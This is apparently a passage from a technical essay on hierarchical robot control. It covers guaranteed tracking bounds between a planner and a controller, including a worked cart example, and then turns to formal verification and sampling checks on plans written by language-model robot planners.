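The quadrotor's tracking model has ten state variables for its position, velocity, tilt angles and tilt rates. The planner could move at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, and the wind could add up to 0.1 m/s. The resulting bound was 0.81 m in each direction. In a simulated flight, the quadrotor could detect obstacles only within 2 m, but it stayed inside the bound throughout and hit nothing.

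### A case to solve by hand

A cart on a straight track shows where such a number comes from. The planner moves a point along the track at speeds up to *v* and can reverse its direction instantly. The controller can accelerate the cart at up to *a* in either direction, and there is no wind.

Suppose the planner has been moving right at full speed *v* for a long time. The cart must also have reached speed *v*, or it would have fallen behind without limit. Suppose it trails the plan by a distance *L* when the planner reverses. At its maximum acceleration *a*, the cart takes a time of 2v/a to go from full speed right to full speed left, and it ends up where it was when the planner reversed. In that time the plan has moved left by 2v²/a, so the cart, which was *L* to the left of the plan, is now 2v²/a − *L* to the right of it.

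The worst error is therefore at least the larger of *L* and 2v²/a − *L*. The two are equal when *L* = v²/a, so no controller can guarantee an error smaller than v²/a.

A controller can also achieve this. Let *r* be the cart's position minus the plan's, let *w* be the cart's velocity, and let *E* = v²/a. The cart never exceeds speed *v*, and it keeps two conditions true:

$$r-\frac{(v-w)^2}{2a}\ge -E,\qquad r+\frac{(v+w)^2}{2a}\le E$$

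The fraction in the first condition is how much farther the cart would fall behind if the planner moved right at full speed and the cart accelerated to match its speed. The second condition covers the case where the planner moves left. If the first condition is about to fail, the cart accelerates right. The condition's left-hand side then changes at a rate of *v* minus the plan's velocity, which is never negative, so the condition continues to hold. Accelerating left keeps the second condition true in the same way.

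The only danger is that both conditions might require action at once. The room between them is 2E − (v² + w²)/a, which shrinks to zero only when the cart is at full speed. There, the cart has to cruise while the planner cruises and brake when the planner turns. (A controller that can't see the plan's velocity needs a slightly larger *E*, by as small an amount as the designer likes.)

With *v* = 0.5 m/s and *a* = 2 m/s², the best guaranteed error is 0.125 m. A cart that sits exactly on the plan does worse:

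| Cart's position while the planner cruises | Error before the reversal | Largest error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 m behind the plan | 0.125 m | 0.125 m |
| Exactly on the plan | 0 m | 0.25 m |

Scoring the two carts by average error on long straight runs would favor the second, even though it needs twice the safety margin. The margin also grows with the square of the planner's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the margin. The 0.125 m margin is needed because the planning model ignores inertia. If the planner respected the cart's acceleration limit, the cart could copy its every move exactly.

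The quadrotor needs a larger margin, 0.81 m. At its maximum permitted tilt of 10 degrees, it accelerates at about 1.7 m/s², for which v²/a is only 0.14 m. Most of the difference probably comes from the time the drone takes to tilt before it can accelerate, roughly 0.8 seconds in the model's equations. Wind accounts for some of the rest.

### How firm the number is

In an extended version of the method, *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) allowed the same quadrotor to tilt up to 20 degrees and reported a bound of about 0.9 m. Allowing more tilt can't worsen the best possible guarantee, so the increase over the earlier version must come from how the two versions measured the gap or approximated the solution on a grid. The published bound is a numerical estimate, even though the theorem is exact.

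The bounds also tend to be larger than the actual errors, because real planners and winds seldom match the worst case. A simulated car stayed within 0.05 units of its plan, against a bound of 0.065. In another test, a quadrotor's position error stayed below 0.45 m, while the smallest bound was 1.11 m. The quadrotor's bound grew with time, because the planner could outrun the quadrotor given enough time. Using the smaller bounds for the early part of each plan cut the flight from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

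Solving the chase takes a lot of computation. The car had five state variables, and the computation took 23 hours, which Chen and colleagues describe as the limit of what is practical. The ten-variable quadrotor was feasible only because its equations split into three smaller problems. The method also assumes perfect sensing and a perfectly accurate tracking model.

### Translating abstract commands

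FaSTrack's bound is one instance of a more general idea called approximate simulation, which Girard and Pappas (2009) developed in *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation*. It starts from a simple abstract system, used for planning, and a full concrete system, which is the machine. An interface translates each command for the abstract system into a command for the machine, taking account of the present state of both. A simulation function $\mathcal V$ then has to meet two conditions:

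- It is never smaller than the distance between the two systems' outputs, such as their positions.
- It falls whenever it is larger than γ(‖u₂‖), where u₂ is the abstract command and γ is a function that grows with the command's size.

Since $\mathcal V$ falls whenever it is above that level, it can never climb past both its starting value and the level set by the largest command. The distance between the outputs therefore satisfies

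$$\lVert y_1(t)-y_2(t)\rVert\le\max\{\mathcal V(x_1(0),x_2(0)),\ \gamma(\lVert u_2\rVert_\infty)\}$$

Here *x* and *y* stand for states and outputs, with 1 for the machine and 2 for the abstract system. A designer can tighten the guarantee by starting the two systems close together or by limiting the planner to smaller commands.

For linear systems, the interface has a simple form:

$$u_1=Ru_2+Qx_2+K(x_1-Px_2)$$

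The matrix *P* converts the abstract state into the corresponding machine state. The last term pushes the machine back towards that state, and the first two terms supply the effort that the plan requires. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) also gives a procedure for constructing the abstract system. The linear result places no limit on how hard the machine can push, but a real motor has a maximum force, and if the interface commands more, the bound no longer applies.

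Guarantees are harder to obtain for nonlinear machines. *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) constructs an abstract system and an interface for some of them, but only if a controller can stabilise the machine and small changes in the machine's state cause only proportionally small changes in its output.

### A bound that ignores the wind

The original theory leaves out disturbances. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2020) shows what happens when one occurs. In a simulation, the planner steered a robot through a narrow passage by choosing its velocity, while the controller could set only how fast the robot's acceleration changed. Without disturbances, the robot stayed within the bound of 0.2258 units.

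They then added a steady push, like a constant wind, and kept the old bound. The robot drifted out of its supposedly safe region and hit the walls. To correct the bound, they added a second term to the command's term:

$$\gamma_1(\lVert d\rVert_\infty)+\gamma_2(\lVert u_2\rVert_\infty)$$

where *d* is the disturbance. The new bound was 0.6767, three times the old one, and with this margin the robot reached its goal safely. The interface was the same in both cases. The robot had crashed because the planner relied on the wrong number.

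Sudden shoves need a separate analysis because an idealised shove is infinitely strong for an instant. Each shove makes the simulation function jump by a limited amount, and the function then takes time to fall again. In the example this took about 0.9 seconds, so the effects of shoves 2.5 seconds apart could not accumulate, and the bound was 0.678.

The wider margin also has a drawback, since the robot needs wider gaps. A robot that may stray by 0.2258 to either side can pass through a gap about 0.45 wide, while one that may stray by 0.6767 needs about 1.35. In tighter surroundings, the planner would correctly report that it had no safe route, even if the robot would usually have got through.

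### The constraint between the layers

Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, derive the split between planner and controller from a single large problem, which is to find one policy that completes the task, obeys the physics and avoids every forbidden state. They then introduce a second copy of the machine's path, called the reference *r*, and require it to equal the real path *x*, so the problem is still equivalent to the original at this point.

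The split comes from dropping the requirement that *r* = *x*. The planner now chooses a reference that completes the task, and the controller gets as close to it as it can. Each problem is far easier than the original, but the machine may not be able to follow the reference exactly, so the planner has to leave room for the controller's error. In one example, a small robot must stay inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. If its controller can guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the planner has to keep the reference between −0.95 and 0.95.

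Matni and colleagues acknowledge that the usual controllers in such systems have no guaranteed error bound. Designers then have to guess the bound of 0.05. Matni and colleagues also list several open problems, including uncertainty, learning, how many layers a system should have, and what information the layers should exchange.

Yang and Matni (2024), in *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning*, tackled the case where the controller is still learning. Their planner sends *r* + ν in place of *r*, where ν is a correction that a network learns from the difference between reference and outcome:

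$$\nu_{\text{new}}=\nu+(r-x)$$

If the planner wants a cup at 40 cm and the controller stops at 38 cm, the correction becomes 2 cm. The planner then sends 42 cm, the cup arrives at 40 cm, and the correction stays at 2 cm. Like naming a point slightly beyond the sink, this compensates for the controller's error, but here the system stores the intended and commanded points separately. An engineer can therefore compare the outcome with the intention, and can discard the correction when the controller is repaired. For a standard class of linear problems, the paper proves that the learned correction comes close to the best one if the controller tracks accurately enough, but it doesn't prove a worst-case error bound.

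### What the proofs need

All these bounds require a model of how the machine moves, a limit on disturbances, and a command with a fixed meaning, so that the distance between plan and outcome is a definite number.

A VLA rarely meets these conditions. Engineers know the mechanics of a robot arm well, but the arm's behaviour also depends on a large network that turns camera images into motions, and no short equation describes that network. The objects add uncertainty because a glass may slip or a plastic bag may fold. A limit on disturbances would also have to cover events such as a guest picking up the glass. The instruction "put the glass in the sink" has no agreed measure of error, since a glass lying on its side may be a complete success or failure depending on the purpose of the instruction. A cache passed directly between two language models has an even less fixed meaning, which makes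 error harder to define.

Giving a waypoint in metres makes the command's meaning clear but doesn't ensure that the controller follows it. A controller with an endpoint sensitivity of 0.6%, like Xie and colleagues' first version, could miss the commanded point by any distance.

FaSTrack partly avoids this problem. Because any controller may act while the gap is small, a learned controller could fly a drone most of the time, with the safety controller taking over near the edge of the bound. The guarantee then depends on the safety controller and the physical model, so the learned network doesn't have to be predictable. This works when the danger is a collision and the plan is a path through space. It would not help with the screw task, where the arm moved smoothly to the wrong object, because a tracking bound limits where the machine goes but not which object it holds.

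### Checking the route behind a call

Without a physical bound, engineers can still check some of what a command permits. Robot planners often send commands such as "go to the hall" and leave the route to the navigation software. A safety monitor that checks only the commands would approve this command even if the shortest route to the hall ran through a construction area that the robot must not enter.

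Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, close this gap with action contracts. A contract lists every route and side effect that a call may produce on a map of connected regions. An inspection call, for example, may include an unmentioned trip to the object. GARV then explores every combination of the robot's location, the step of the plan it has reached and the state of the safety monitor. There are three main results:

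- If no permitted route breaks a rule, GARV certifies the plan.
- If some route does, GARV returns that route as a counterexample.
- If the navigation software can be made to follow a chosen route, GARV looks for the cheapest safe one that still visits the planned destinations.

A check needs to cover every route the software may take, including those it wouldn't normally choose. If the check shows only that a safe route exists, the software also has to keep to that route.

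In 28 test cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected two plans that were openly unsafe. The researchers built these cases to contain the fault, so they show that the method works as designed, not how often real plans hide a hazard. A second test used plans that a language-model planner had written and safety rules from an existing monitor:

| Result | Cases |
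|---|---|
| Monitor approved the calls, but the route was unsafe | 2 |
| Monitor had already blocked the calls | 2 |
| Safe plan accepted | 5 |
| Error in the format or the checker, so no verdict | 5 |

More than a third of these cases produced no verdict. The two hidden hazards occurred on a map where the only way to reach the laboratory was through the construction area, so no route could have made those plans safe.

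Das and colleagues also placed a forbidden region on the shortest route in 30 larger maps and allowed detours of different lengths. GARV found a safe route in 72 of 90 trials, but no safe route within the permitted length in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden region from the map gave the same answers in all 90. GARV should be more useful for rules that depend on history, such as a ban on entering an area before passing a checkpoint.

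The certificate covers only what the map and the contract include. A certified plan can still break the rule if the map is missing a door, or if the software cuts through the construction area when the corridor is busy and the contract doesn't mention this. All the tests used maps on a computer, with no robot. In principle, a tracking bound could extend the guarantee to a robot's physical motion by showing that the robot stays inside the regions its certified route passes through.

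### Rules that a robot can check

A rule such as "stop when you see a person" needs definitions of "stop" and "see a person" that a program can test. In *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes these definitions as part of each reusable skill. They translate the robot's readings and commands into simple statements, such as "person observed", that are true or false at each moment. Each skill also contains a formal rule for what it should achieve and a template that guides the planner.

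A model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a model, first tests whether the skill's rule contradicts the general safety rules. One round of corrections at this stage raised the share of consistent skills from 89% to 97%. The planner then writes a plan, a program converts it into a model, and the checker looks for a sequence that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the language model receives a description of the violation (for instance, that the robot did not stop in the step after it observed a person) and revises the skill. Later plans based on the same skill benefit from the correction.

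The tests used a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, with 11 safety rules and 400 generated plans. Compliance with the rules reached 97.2% after fewer than 100 optimisation samples. When skills were refined only by observing their performance, more than 5% of plans still broke the rules.

The researchers score each plan by the share of the 11 rules it satisfies. If 97.2% is the average of those scores, between about 3% and 31% of plans broke at least one rule, depending on whether the violations were concentrated in a few plans or spread across many. The checker identified these violations, so an operator could refuse to run those plans.

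Plans that pass because a definition is wrong are more dangerous. Suppose the language model defines "stop" as a commanded speed of zero. A heavy robot may roll on for half a metre after that command, and the checker will still record that it stopped. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as conditional on correct definitions. A tracking model would catch this particular mistake because it includes inertia, but someone would have to build one for the robot.

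### Choosing among several motions

GARV and VASO check plans, but an approved plan can still go wrong when the controller carries it out. *Do What You Say* (October 2025) checks the actions of VLAs that write a plan in words before they act. The method samples several action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and runs the one whose predicted outcome best fits the plan.

A robot can make use of the randomness in its controller's output by sampling several candidate motions and running one that a judge approves. If each candidate has a 30% chance of fitting the plan, independently of the others, at least one of eight will fit in 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, of cases. But the robot still has to pick out a good one. Suppose the judge approves 90% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones, and the robot runs an approved candidate at random. Good candidates make up 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or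 about 66%, of those approved. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that the robot has an approved motion to run, but that motion will still be wrong about a third of the time. A judge that ranks candidates can do better than one that only approves or rejects them, but errors that it repeats across samples will limit it too.

Sampling also can't produce a motion that the controller never makes. In the screw task, eight samples might all have ended at the wrong object. A system that runs the best candidate therefore needs a minimum score below which it stops and returns control to the planner.

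The candidate with the highest score can be one that the model has scored too highly, a problem shared by planners that search a learned model. Drawing candidates from the controller's own output should limit this, as keeping the search near recorded movements did for Caselli and colleagues. Prediction also takes time, and a guest may move the glass while the system is still comparing ways to reach it.

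The check compares motions with the stated plan, so it will not detect when the planner has mistaken the glass for rubbish. A separate rule against throwing away glasses could prevent the glass from being thrown away, provided the rule's definition of a glass is better than the planner's.
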